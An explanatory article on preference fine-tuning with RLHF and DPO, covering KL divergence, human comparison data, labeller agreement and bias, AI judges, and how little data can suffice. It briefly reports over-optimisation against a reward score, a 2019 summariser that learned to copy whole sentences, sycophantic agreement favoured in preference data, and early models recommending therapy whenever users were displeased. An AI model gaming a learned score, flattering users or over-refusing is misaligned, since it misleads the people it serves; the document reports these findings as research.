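# Preference fine-tuning with RLHF and DPO: how small amounts of human data shift a pretrained language model

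## What preference fine-tuning is and the order of its steps

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of language model training that starts with a model that already writes fluent text. Developers collect comparisons in which a person or another model has marked one of two answers as better. They then adjust the language model to make answers like the better one more likely and answers like the worse one less likely. One of the two main methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the comparisons to train a separate scoring model, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. The other, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a scoring model. RLHF became standard after OpenAI used it in 2022 for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. DPO followed in 2023 as a simpler alternative.

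### A distribution over answers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a model given "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students" and smaller amounts to thousands of other tokens. To produce text, software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

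A whole answer therefore has a probability too. It is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. With x for the prompt and y for an answer of n tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over every possible answer to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in a given situation. The literature on preference training uses the term for the model being trained, with the prompt as the situation and the complete answer as the action.

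Pretraining initially sets these probabilities. The model processes trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web, and at each position an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The loss at each position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so the loss is about 2.5 if p is 8% and 0.7 if p is 50%. The result is called a base model. A question on a web page has many likely continuations, and nothing in pretraining favours a useful answer over the others.

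*Training Pipeline*, a set of slides from Calvin University, lists four completions that a model might produce for the prompt "What is the capital of France?" They are a set of multiple-choice options, further questions about the capitals of England, Belgium and Italy, the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." and the single word "Paris". The model could just as naturally continue the prompt as a forum post, with the writer adding that they need the answer for a crossword. Some of these continuations answer the question, so the model already behaves as a user wants with some probability, and further training only has to raise that probability.

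Real models show the same pattern. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) prints two outputs for the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, gave the right name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further from the same base model, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped. Lambert picked these single outputs as illustrations, but both contain the fact and differ only in the text around it. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described a similar case in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the base model GPT-3 might go on to gravity, relativity and the Big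 Bang, as if the request were "text on a random webpage".

### From demonstrations to comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes most of this. Developers write or collect example prompts with good answers, then continue training the model on them with the same next-token prediction used in pretraining. Every example is a request followed by an answer, so quiz lists and forum posts lose nearly all of their probability.

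SFT raises the probability of one particular answer, token by token, and its data contain no answers to avoid. Lambert contrasts this with preference training, which works on whole answers and uses negative as well as positive information. In one of his examples, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one acknowledges the stress, then suggests one practice run and choosing one or two points for the audience to remember. Both are fluent and on topic, and a model after SFT could produce either. If a person marks the warmer reply as preferred and the blunt one as rejected, the prompt and the two replies form a preference pair, the basic unit of data for both RLHF and DPO.

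Preference fine-tuning asks people to compare answers, rather than write ideal ones or give each a mark, mostly because comparing is easier. Barolo notes that an annotator who writes demonstrations has to produce an expert answer on every topic, while one who compares only has to recognise the better of two. Writing down a scoring rule is harder still. The lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* illustrates this with a question about two backflips. Anyone can see which is better, but few people could express the difference as an exact formula, and the same is true of tact or clarity in writing. Different annotators also use marks out of ten differently, although such marks would seem more informative than comparisons.

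Comparisons have a cost too. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a bare choice between two answers may hide how strong the preference was. The usual way to recover a scale is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a score r and that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

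If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Over many comparisons, a large lead should therefore produce near-unanimous choices and a small one should produce split votes. Standard RLHF and DPO both assume this relationship between scores and choices.

### Measuring how far the model moves

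Before preference training begins, developers store a frozen copy of the model. This copy is the reference model, the fixed point from which they measure the movement of the policy. The measure is KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) × ln [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The sum runs over all possible answers y. Each answer contributes the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed, weighted by how often the policy now gives that answer. The total is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The table below uses invented figures for the question about France.

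| Continuation | Base model | After SFT (reference model) | After preference training (policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More quiz questions | 35% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Multiple-choice options | 25% | about 0% | about 0% |
| A forum post | 20% | about 0% | about 0% |
| "Paris" | 12% | 80% | 20% |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | 8% | 20% | 80% |

After SFT only two answers remain, so the sum has two terms: 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) = 1.11 − 0.28 = 0.83. If preference training had made the full sentence certain, the divergence would have been ln(1/0.2), or 1.61. Making an answer certain when the reference model gives it once in a million tries would take a divergence of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. Shifting probability between answers that are already common therefore takes much less divergence than making a very rare answer common.

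This fits OpenAI's account in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which says that the training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. OpenAI inferred this from the fact that the training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. The superficial alignment hypothesis goes further and holds that later training mostly selects a format and style. Lambert thinks the "unlocking" view holds only for light training recipes.

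The divergence also enters the training itself. In RLHF the policy should earn a high score without moving too far, and a weight called beta sets the exchange rate between the two aims. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the objective, which in words is to maximise:

average score − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Suppose the full sentence about Paris scores 1 and the bare word scores 0. The shift from 20% to 80% then raises the average score by 0.6. With beta at 0.1, the penalty is 0.08, far less than the gain. With beta at 1, the penalty is 0.83, which exceeds the gain, and the best policy gives the full sentence only about 40% of the time. A large beta therefore keeps the policy close to the reference model. The penalty is necessary because the score is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. If the model is trained too hard on the score, the score can keep rising while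 the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. DPO has no separate penalty, but beta and the reference model both appear inside its loss.

### The steps in order

1. Developers turn the base model into one that answers requests, by supervised fine-tuning. A frozen copy of the result becomes the reference model.
2. They collect comparisons. Typically the fine-tuned model writes two or more answers to each of a new set of prompts, and people or an AI judge mark the better one. Answers from the model in training, or from a recent version of it, are on-policy data. Some teams also use pairs that other models wrote.
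3. They train on the pairs by one of two routes. In RLHF they first train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. The policy then writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. In the early systems that algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In DPO a single loss function raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with where the reference model had them, and in the basic version the policy writes no new answers during training.
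4. They evaluate the result against the model they started from, both on the qualities the comparisons were about and on abilities that training may have damaged.

Training on demonstrations comes first because the later steps work better once the model usually answers questions. If most of its answers were still lists of quiz questions, annotators would spend their effort rejecting those, and their choices would provide little information about tone or accuracy. Reinforcement learning also depends on the starting point, because it can only strengthen answers that the model already produces at least occasionally. Developers can go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, but then the model has to learn from the score what demonstrations would teach it more efficiently.

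In practice, few developers go through these steps just once. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, production teams keep revising the preference data, reward models and evaluation prompts, so RLHF is closer to a continuing process than to a single algorithm. Developers can also combine the two routes. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how Meta did this for Llama 3 in 2024, over six rounds. In each round, Meta used a reward model to pick the best of several sampled answers, used those answers for further SFT, and then applied DPO.

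### Preference training in late 2026

Around 2022, RLHF was the main part of training after pretraining. It is now one stage among several, and usually not the largest. Much of the effort has moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the score comes from an automatic check such as a unit test or a known answer. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) explains that preference tuning trains taste against a learned judge, while verifiable rewards replace that judge with a program. Reinforcement learning has also grown quickly relative to pretraining. According to the lecture slides *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. For Beam, which Reflection released in October 2026, it took more than 1.7 times as many, although GPU-hours overstate its share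 of actual computation because much of the time goes into sampling answers. Base models have changed too, because developers now add worked reasoning to the last part of pretraining. Lambert doubts that a base model with almost no reasoning ability still exists.

Many developers also train separate specialist models and merge them at the end, partly because training on mathematics, code and agentic tasks in one run eventually improves some abilities at the expense of others, as Lambert and Timbers explain. Usually, the final model writes answers and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the specialist for that kind of task. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve such specialists. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two: an agentic expert, which learned from nearly one million verifiable tasks, and an alignment expert for helpfulness,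 safety and conversation. The alignment expert receives the preference training for helpfulness, using AI feedback, in which a language model compares the answers. People still define the target, since every two weeks Reflection collected new human ratings on 200 to 300 prompts, with five annotators for each pair of answers, and used them to recalibrate its AI judges. At the end, Reflection's evaluation judge predicted that Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with a rival model, GLM-5.2, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%.

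## Collecting human comparisons

Developers choose prompts, sample two answers to each, record which answer a labeller prefers, and filter out doubtful pairs. RLHF and DPO both learn from the stored pairs, so the model also learns any errors in them.

### Choosing prompts and sampling answers

Prompts should resemble the requests that the finished model will receive. OpenAI had few such requests when it started on InstructGPT, so its labellers wrote the first prompts themselves. Later, it mostly used prompts that customers had typed into a trial interface, with at most 200 from any one user (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled public chatbot logs by topic, complexity and language for Nvidia's open dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, so that simple requests would not make up most of it.

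A labeller who judges answers to someone else's prompt has to guess what that person wanted. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024), human judges struggled in many cases to infer another person's preferences. If the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, they don't have to guess, and the conversation can continue from the chosen answer. But people may reward answers that agree with what they have just written. Lambert lists this as an open question and notes that separating the two roles makes long conversations impractical, because someone has to pick an answer before the next message can be written.

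The answers may come from one model or from several. Wang and colleagues used 17 models and always paired answers from two different ones. Other teams get on-policy data by sampling answers from the model being trained. OpenAI showed its InstructGPT labellers between four and nine answers and asked for a ranking. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36, all from one reading of the prompt. But these pairs overlap heavily. When OpenAI shuffled them into the data as if they were independent, its reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, so it kept all the pairs from each prompt in the same batch.

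### Recording the choice

Labellers can compare answers or rate each one separately. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both for the same answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The strength of preference correlated closely with the difference in ratings (0.90), but labellers still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings. Comparisons pick up differences that a five-point rating misses, while ratings show whether both answers were good or both bad. Reward models trained on the two formats performed about equally well, but the formats aren't interchangeable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that preferences inferred from ratings often disagree with those inferred from rankings.

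Most comparison scales also record how strong the preference is. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". An eight-point scale has four levels on each side and no middle. Allowing ties avoids forcing a choice between equally good answers, but the argument against them is that labellers use the middle option to avoid careful reading. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues barred ties for this reason and offered a "neither response is valid" option. Labellers' votes still averaged roughly zero on 22% of pairs, and the team left those out of training. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) had no tie option either. Labellers were told to choose a button near the middle when two answers were equally good or bad, and the team then discarded the weakest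 preferences. Near-ties therefore tend to be left out of the training data whether or not the scale allows ties.

Developers can pay labellers or collect votes from users of a product. They can teach detailed rules to paid labellers and test them. For Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, labellers needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for code; they could search the web but not use language models. The vendor for an earlier Nvidia dataset had at least two people review each annotation and removed labellers it did not trust, according to *HelpSteer2* (2024). Product users judge answers to their own requests, but nobody checks how carefully they read. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, warns that some users may vote on length, tone or formatting without reading both answers.

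### One comparison from prompt to record

In one example from Anthropic's instructions to labellers, a user who has a cat and has just got a dog asks how to introduce them. Bai and colleagues discuss several possible answers, including two poor ones. One includes an invented statistic and advises feeding the animals right next to each other at every meal, which the instructions describe as incorrect. The other says the pets sound cute and asks for a description, which is friendly but unhelpful.

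Suppose a model produced these two answers in that order. Three labellers score them on Nvidia's scale, from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), and give +1, +2 and +3. The mean is +2, so the stored record looks like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | How should we introduce our new dog to our cat? |
| Preferred answer | They sound cute! Can you describe them in more detail? |
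| Rejected answer | 70% of owners have this problem. Feed them side by side at every meal. |
| Votes | +1, +2, +3 |
| Overall strength | +2 |

Basic versions of RLHF and DPO use only the first three fields, which don't record that the preferred answer is useless, only that it is better than the other one. This pair teaches the model to prefer an idle question to confident bad advice. To learn what to recommend, the model needs a comparison that includes good advice, such as introducing the animals slowly. The preferred answer can also be false. Bai and colleagues told labellers that "lying isn't helpful", yet labellers often preferred answers with web links that did not work.

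### How often labellers agree

Labellers agree on roughly three-quarters of pairs, compared with the half expected if they chose at random. The earliest figures below come from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020).

| Source | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labellers with each other | 72% |
| | Labellers with researchers | 77% |
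| | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Screened labellers with each other | 73% |
| | Unscreened labellers with each other | 77% |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers with researchers | 63% |

Researchers agreed with each other no more often than with labellers, which suggests that many pairs were hard to judge. In the summary project, agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 85% on the easiest, and researchers reached about 95% when they discussed the pairs first.

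If each labeller independently picks the better answer with probability p, two labellers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 72% therefore implies a p of 0.83, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.6 between the two answers in the Bradley-Terry model. The majority of three such labellers would be right 92% of the time and would match a fourth labeller's choice 78% of the time. This is close to OpenAI's result, in which taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. OpenAI still usually collected only one label per pair so that it could cover more pairs.

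People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 choices after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the result supports dropping weak preferences.

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia filtered more strictly, keeping the three votes closest to each other for each pair and dropping the pair if those votes still spanned more than two points. Votes of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, leave −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair would be dropped. In HelpSteer2-Preference, these rules and the removal of pairs that averaged zero raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.88 on weighted kappa, a measure that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Much of that rise is automatic, because the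 rules remove votes and pairs that show disagreement. In OpenAI's work on summaries, by contrast, filtering generally made the reward model less accurate, and keeping even low-confidence labels worked better than leaving them out.

Filtering also removes questions on which people really differ. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found diverging preferences in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset with four labellers per pair. Some of that divergence may reflect different values, and some may come from people with no settled view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent annotators from existing data. This reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, so those annotators were not just adding random noise. Repeating questions can identify inconsistent annotators, but not a labeller who consistently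 takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while others take it to mean "emotionally supportive".

### Weekly rounds and vendor contracts

OpenAI first tried collecting labels continuously on a model's answers while training the model on those labels. By the time it identified a careless labeller, it might already have trained the model on that person's labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports a worse problem. OpenAI told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and repetition in summaries but did not mention copying. The resulting model copied whole sentences 98% of the time on news articles, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 84% of cases. OpenAI noticed the copying too late and recommended collecting labels in batches.

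Anthropic's 2022 assistant used batches. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two answers at each turn and continued from the one they chose. About 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data, and Anthropic assessed them mainly on the quality of their writing. At first they talked to a model without RLHF training, then to one that sampled several answers, usually 16, and showed the ones that an early reward model scored highest. In the last phase, which lasted about five weeks, Anthropic repeated a roughly weekly cycle:

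1. Train new reward models on all the comparisons so far.
2. Train new policies against them.
3. Put the best policies in front of the crowdworkers and add their choices to the data.

Bai and colleagues wanted comparisons between better answers because their reward models were unreliable at high scores. The comparisons did get harder, with the final reward model predicting 74% of choices from the first phase, 70% from the second and 67% from the weekly rounds. To keep the answers varied, Anthropic deployed several versions of the model at once. It also let some workers edit an answer, and recorded the edited version as preferred to the original.

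To collect safety data, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers try to provoke harmful answers and mark the more harmful answer in each pair. This design was flawed because models could learn from the data what to avoid, but not how to refuse thoughtfully. Some early models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team advised others to have labellers choose the better answer instead.

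Most companies buy comparisons from a vendor, and little about these deals is public. In Lambert's account, a small contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with a delivery every week. Buyer and vendor use the first weeks to correct the instructions, and the buyer expects to discard more of these early batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. The buyer needs its training and evaluation software working before the first delivery so that it can tell the vendor what to change. A buyer that isn't ready may not be able to delay, because vendors schedule their labellers weeks or months ahead.

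The choice of vendor may affect the labels too. In HelpSteer3-Preference, labellers from Scale AI often gave strong preferences, while those from Translated, who handled the multilingual prompts, gave weaker ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two groups were trained differently, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

### Biases and how to find them

Independent errors largely cancel out over many labels, but a bias that labellers share does not. The simplest check for a length bias is to compare the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that these averaged 956 and 940 characters respectively, a gap of less than 2%. Another check is to count how many choices a simple rule predicts. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that picking the longer answer matches 57% of human votes on Chatbot Arena,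 a public site where users compare chatbots. Chance would be 50%, so there is a modest bias towards longer answers.

People may prefer longer answers, or answers with headings and lists, because those answers are better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) therefore counted features such as length, list structure and jargon in 2,500 human comparisons, then altered one feature of an answer at a time and asked people to choose again. The link between length and preference barely changed, the link with jargon became weaker, and the link with structure became much stronger, perhaps because people notice an isolated change more easily. The effect of the order in which answers appear is easier to check. In HelpSteer2-Preference, labellers preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Shuffling the order stops this from favouring one model.

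The opening words of an answer may also sway a choice more than the rest does. In *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025), reward models trained on only the first 40–50% of each answer did as well as those trained on full answers, or better. Labellers may have skimmed, or quality may show early. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) changed only the opening, putting "I am a woman." or "I am a man." before identical answers. A reward model trained on votes from a Reddit legal advice forum chose the "woman" version about 90% of the time, while an unbiased one would choose it half the time. This is only indirect evidence about people, since the test measured the reward model, not the voters.

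Detecting a preference for agreement requires judging both how much each answer agrees with the user and whether the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to do this on three datasets. In Anthropic's 2022 data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators from five countries. Agreement is mainly a concern when the user is wrong. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The bias therefore depends heavily on who the judges are and what they are asked to do.

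Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or distressing material may also change what labellers reward. They propose ways to test this but have not measured an effect. Labellers under the same strain could shift together and still agree, so agreement rates would not reveal the problem. Detecting it requires timestamps, labeller identities and comparisons repeated over time. OpenAI's summary project had a partial check of this kind, since most batches included comparisons between a fixed model's summaries and human-written ones. The share of wins for each stayed roughly constant, which is evidence against drift, but this check would miss the effect of strain present from the start.

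### When a model does the judging

Developers use AI feedback when they need more comparisons than people can supply, or cannot afford a vendor. It can also replace only some of the human labels. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness and had a model judge harmlessness against written principles. AI feedback is cheap. A comparison in HelpSteer3-Preference averages about 6,000 characters with its context, or roughly 1,500 tokens. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, a model could read 100,000 such comparisons for $150, although long reasoning before each verdict would multiply the cost.

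AI labels also match human ones fairly well. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed with each other on nearly 80% of pairs and with AI judges on roughly 80–90%. AI judges agreed with each other on more than 90%, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because models with similar training can make the same mistakes.

AI-generated labels inherit the judge's errors and biases. Several widely used datasets relied on GPT-4. Wang and colleagues point out that it chose correctly on only 86% of a standard test and tended to favour its own answers and those of similar models. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) tested one possible cause, familiar wording, by replacing words with synonyms. This changed judges' preferences more when the altered answer was their own, which suggests that familiar wording causes part of the effect. AI judges can also favour length, flattery and specific-looking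 details, according to *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026). Early GPT-4 and Claude judges were influenced by the order of the answers, with a bias of 25–75%, compared with about 5% for Nvidia's labellers.

Human labels therefore remain useful even where AI judges do most of the labeling. Reflection, for example, regularly uses them to recalibrate its AI judges, and in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to annotate data.

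## How much data is needed, and why little can be enough

Developers have changed a model's behaviour with a few thousand comparisons, but they have also collected more than a million for a single family of models. The number they need depends mostly on how simple the target behaviour is and how clearly the comparisons show it.

### From hundreds of comparisons to more than a million

The smallest numbers come from work on robots and games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare video clips one or two seconds long. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. At the other extreme, Meta collected 1.4 million human comparisons for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). In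 *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used a quarter as many comparisons, labeled by AI instead of people. The table also includes LIMA, a 2023 model trained only on demonstrations.

| Source | Year | Task | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Who compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | Simulated robots | none | 700 per task | People |
| | | Atari games | none | 5,500 per game | People |
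| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | 2019 | Style of a story | none | 5,000 choices from four | People |
| | | Summaries | none | 60,000 choices from four | People |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2020 | Summaries | about 117,000, by people | 64,832 | People |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 2022 | General assistant | about 13,000, by people | 33,000 prompts with 4–9 ranked answers | People |
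| LIMA | 2023 | General assistant | 1,000 | none | – |
| *Llama 2* | 2023 | General assistant | 27,540, by people | 1,418,091 | People |
| Lambert and colleagues | 2024 | General assistant | 939,344, by people and AI | 354,192 | AI |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | Dataset only | none | more than 40,000 | People |

The counts measure slightly different things. Choosing the best of four answers gives three pairs, and InstructGPT's rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Meta's total also includes replacements for data that became outdated as the chat model's answers changed.

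Even the largest of these datasets is small next to pretraining. Meta pretrained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. The human comparisons collected for it contain about 1.5 billion tokens, less than a thousandth as many, even counting both answers and the conversation before them. Each choice between two answers holds at most one bit of information, so all 1.4 million choices would fit in a 177-kilobyte file.

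### Style took 5,000 comparisons, and 60,000 mostly taught copying

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (OpenAI, 2019) shows how much the amount of data needed varies between tasks. In the first set of experiments, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continued short book excerpts. Labellers saw four continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one or, in a separate experiment, the most "vividly descriptive".

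People preferred continuations from the model trained on 5,000 human choices to the original model's in 88% of cases for happiness and 86% for descriptiveness. Four times as much data hardly helped, as models trained on 20,000 choices beat those trained on 5,000 only 52% and 53% of the time. Results got worse below 5,000. OpenAI also tried using an existing classifier of positive product reviews as the reward. People preferred the model trained on 5,000 human choices to the one trained with this classifier in 77% of cases, so a small number of labels for the right task worked better than a ready-made score for a similar one.

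Summaries were harder. OpenAI trained models on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 choices, for both Reddit posts and news articles, and the larger datasets did not reliably win:

| Comparison | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 choices beat 15,000 | 79% | 47% |
| 60,000 choices beat 30,000 | 40% | 62% |
| 60,000 choices beat copying the first three sentences | 45% | 40% |

OpenAI attributed the uneven results in the first two rows partly to noise, since two training runs on the same data can end quite differently. The last row is more troubling because labellers still preferred a trivial rule to the trained model after 60,000 choices. As the previous section described, the model itself copied whole sentences in nearly all its news summaries and 71% of the time on Reddit. Copying did keep most of the summaries accurate. OpenAI checked 30 from each source and found 26 and 29 accurate,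 compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained only on human-written summaries.

OpenAI's next summary project, in 2020, used a similar number of comparisons and got a much better result. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. OpenAI gave labellers more detailed instructions and regular feedback, but it also used larger models and started from one already fine-tuned on human summaries. The starting point probably mattered a good deal. In the 2019 experiments, starting with supervised fine-tuning had cut whole-sentence copying to 6% on Reddit and 30% on news.

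### Why a small dataset can be enough

GPT-2 could already write cheerful prose, so the comparisons only had to make it more common. OpenAI aimed for a KL divergence from the original model of 10 for happiness and 6 for descriptiveness. A divergence of 10 is enough to make a continuation certain when the original model produces it once in 22,000 tries, and a divergence of 6 is enough for one it produces once in 400. Such continuations are uncommon, but the original model can already write them. Short, accurate summaries in the model's own words may have been much rarer, given how often the supervised model got facts wrong.

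A simple preference also shows up in almost every pair. Suppose labellers choose the more cheerful answer 60% of the time. In 100 comparisons, chance alone would usually give between 40% and 60%, so the preference would be barely detectable. In 1,000, chance would usually give between 47% and 53%, so the preference would be obvious. If labellers chose the cheerful answer only 51% of the time, the preference would take about 10,000 comparisons to become barely detectable, or about a million if it applied to just one prompt in a hundred. A general assistant needs many preferences that matter only for certain requests, such as when to refuse or how to answer a medical question. This is probably one reason the accuracy of Meta's reward models was still rising with more than a million comparisons.

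In RLHF, the reward model also makes it possible to train the policy on many more samples than humans label. In OpenAI's style experiments, the policy generated 2 million continuations, 400 for every human choice, and the reward model scored all of them. The reward model starts from a pretrained language model, so it does not have to learn from the comparisons what happy writing looks like. Basic DPO also starts from a pretrained model, but it learns only from the answers in the dataset.

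### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The most general explanation for why small datasets can be enough is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. According to this hypothesis, a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", and later training teaches it which formats to use with people. Their evidence was LIMA, a model that became strong at following instructions after training on 1,000 examples. LIMA used only supervised fine-tuning, with no preference data, so the result supports the hypothesis but doesn't show how many comparisons preference fine-tuning needs.

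For *Llama 2*, Meta also got better results when it replaced millions of demonstrations from other sources with several thousand better ones of its own. It stopped collecting them at 27,540, after checking 180 examples and finding that the model's answers were often as good as the annotators'. It then put more of its annotation effort into comparisons.

The hypothesis is hard to test because "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format" have no agreed definitions. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a quantity that can at least be bounded, the length of a computer program. A task T has a set of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at performance level δ is the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

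C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A second version lets the program use a given model's weights, θ, without counting them towards its length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P using θ) ≥ δ }

A program that solves 90% of school maths problems from scratch would presumably be enormous, because it would need code for understanding English and planning each solution. If the program can use a good language model, it may need only a few instructions. According to the hypothesis, many useful tasks require a long program from scratch but only a short one when a language model is available.

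No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built short ones and measured them. Each length is an upper limit, since a shorter program might exist. They counted the script and any data or weights stored in it, but not standard software libraries. Their programs fell into three families:

- Prompting programs store a compressed prompt, with a few examples or an explanation of the task, and leave the model unchanged. These gave the best results at the shortest lengths.
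- Data programs store a compressed set of training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering. These did best at medium lengths.
- Parameter programs store a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, and attach it to the model. These did best at the longest lengths.

The researchers tested three open base models on school maths, translation from English to French and instructions that can be checked automatically. Before adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. Meta's 1.4 million choices would occupy slightly more space, 177 kilobytes, although none of these programs contained preference pairs.

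Getting the best possible result from a base model could take a far longer program. For Olmo 3 7B it took about 625 kilobytes on maths and 3 megabytes on instructions, and for the smaller SmolLM3 it took 6.2 gigabytes on maths. After full post-training (everything developers do after pretraining), programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little further difference to either model. On this account, post-training makes it easy to reach good performance that pretraining has already made possible. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of post-training, because both models' post-training data included training examples for the maths and instruction tests.

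### Does later training also add skill?

Critics of the hypothesis point out that more data keeps helping. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) found that a few examples are generally not enough to reach a model's best performance on a task, and Lambert (2025) made a similar argument. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept this finding but don't think it refutes the hypothesis. Their definition includes a target score because the last few points may require much more information than the first fifty. With Olmo 3 32B, for example, programs much longer than 151 kilobytes brought no substantial improvement on maths. A small dataset can therefore produce most of the improvement, even if a much larger one still adds to it.

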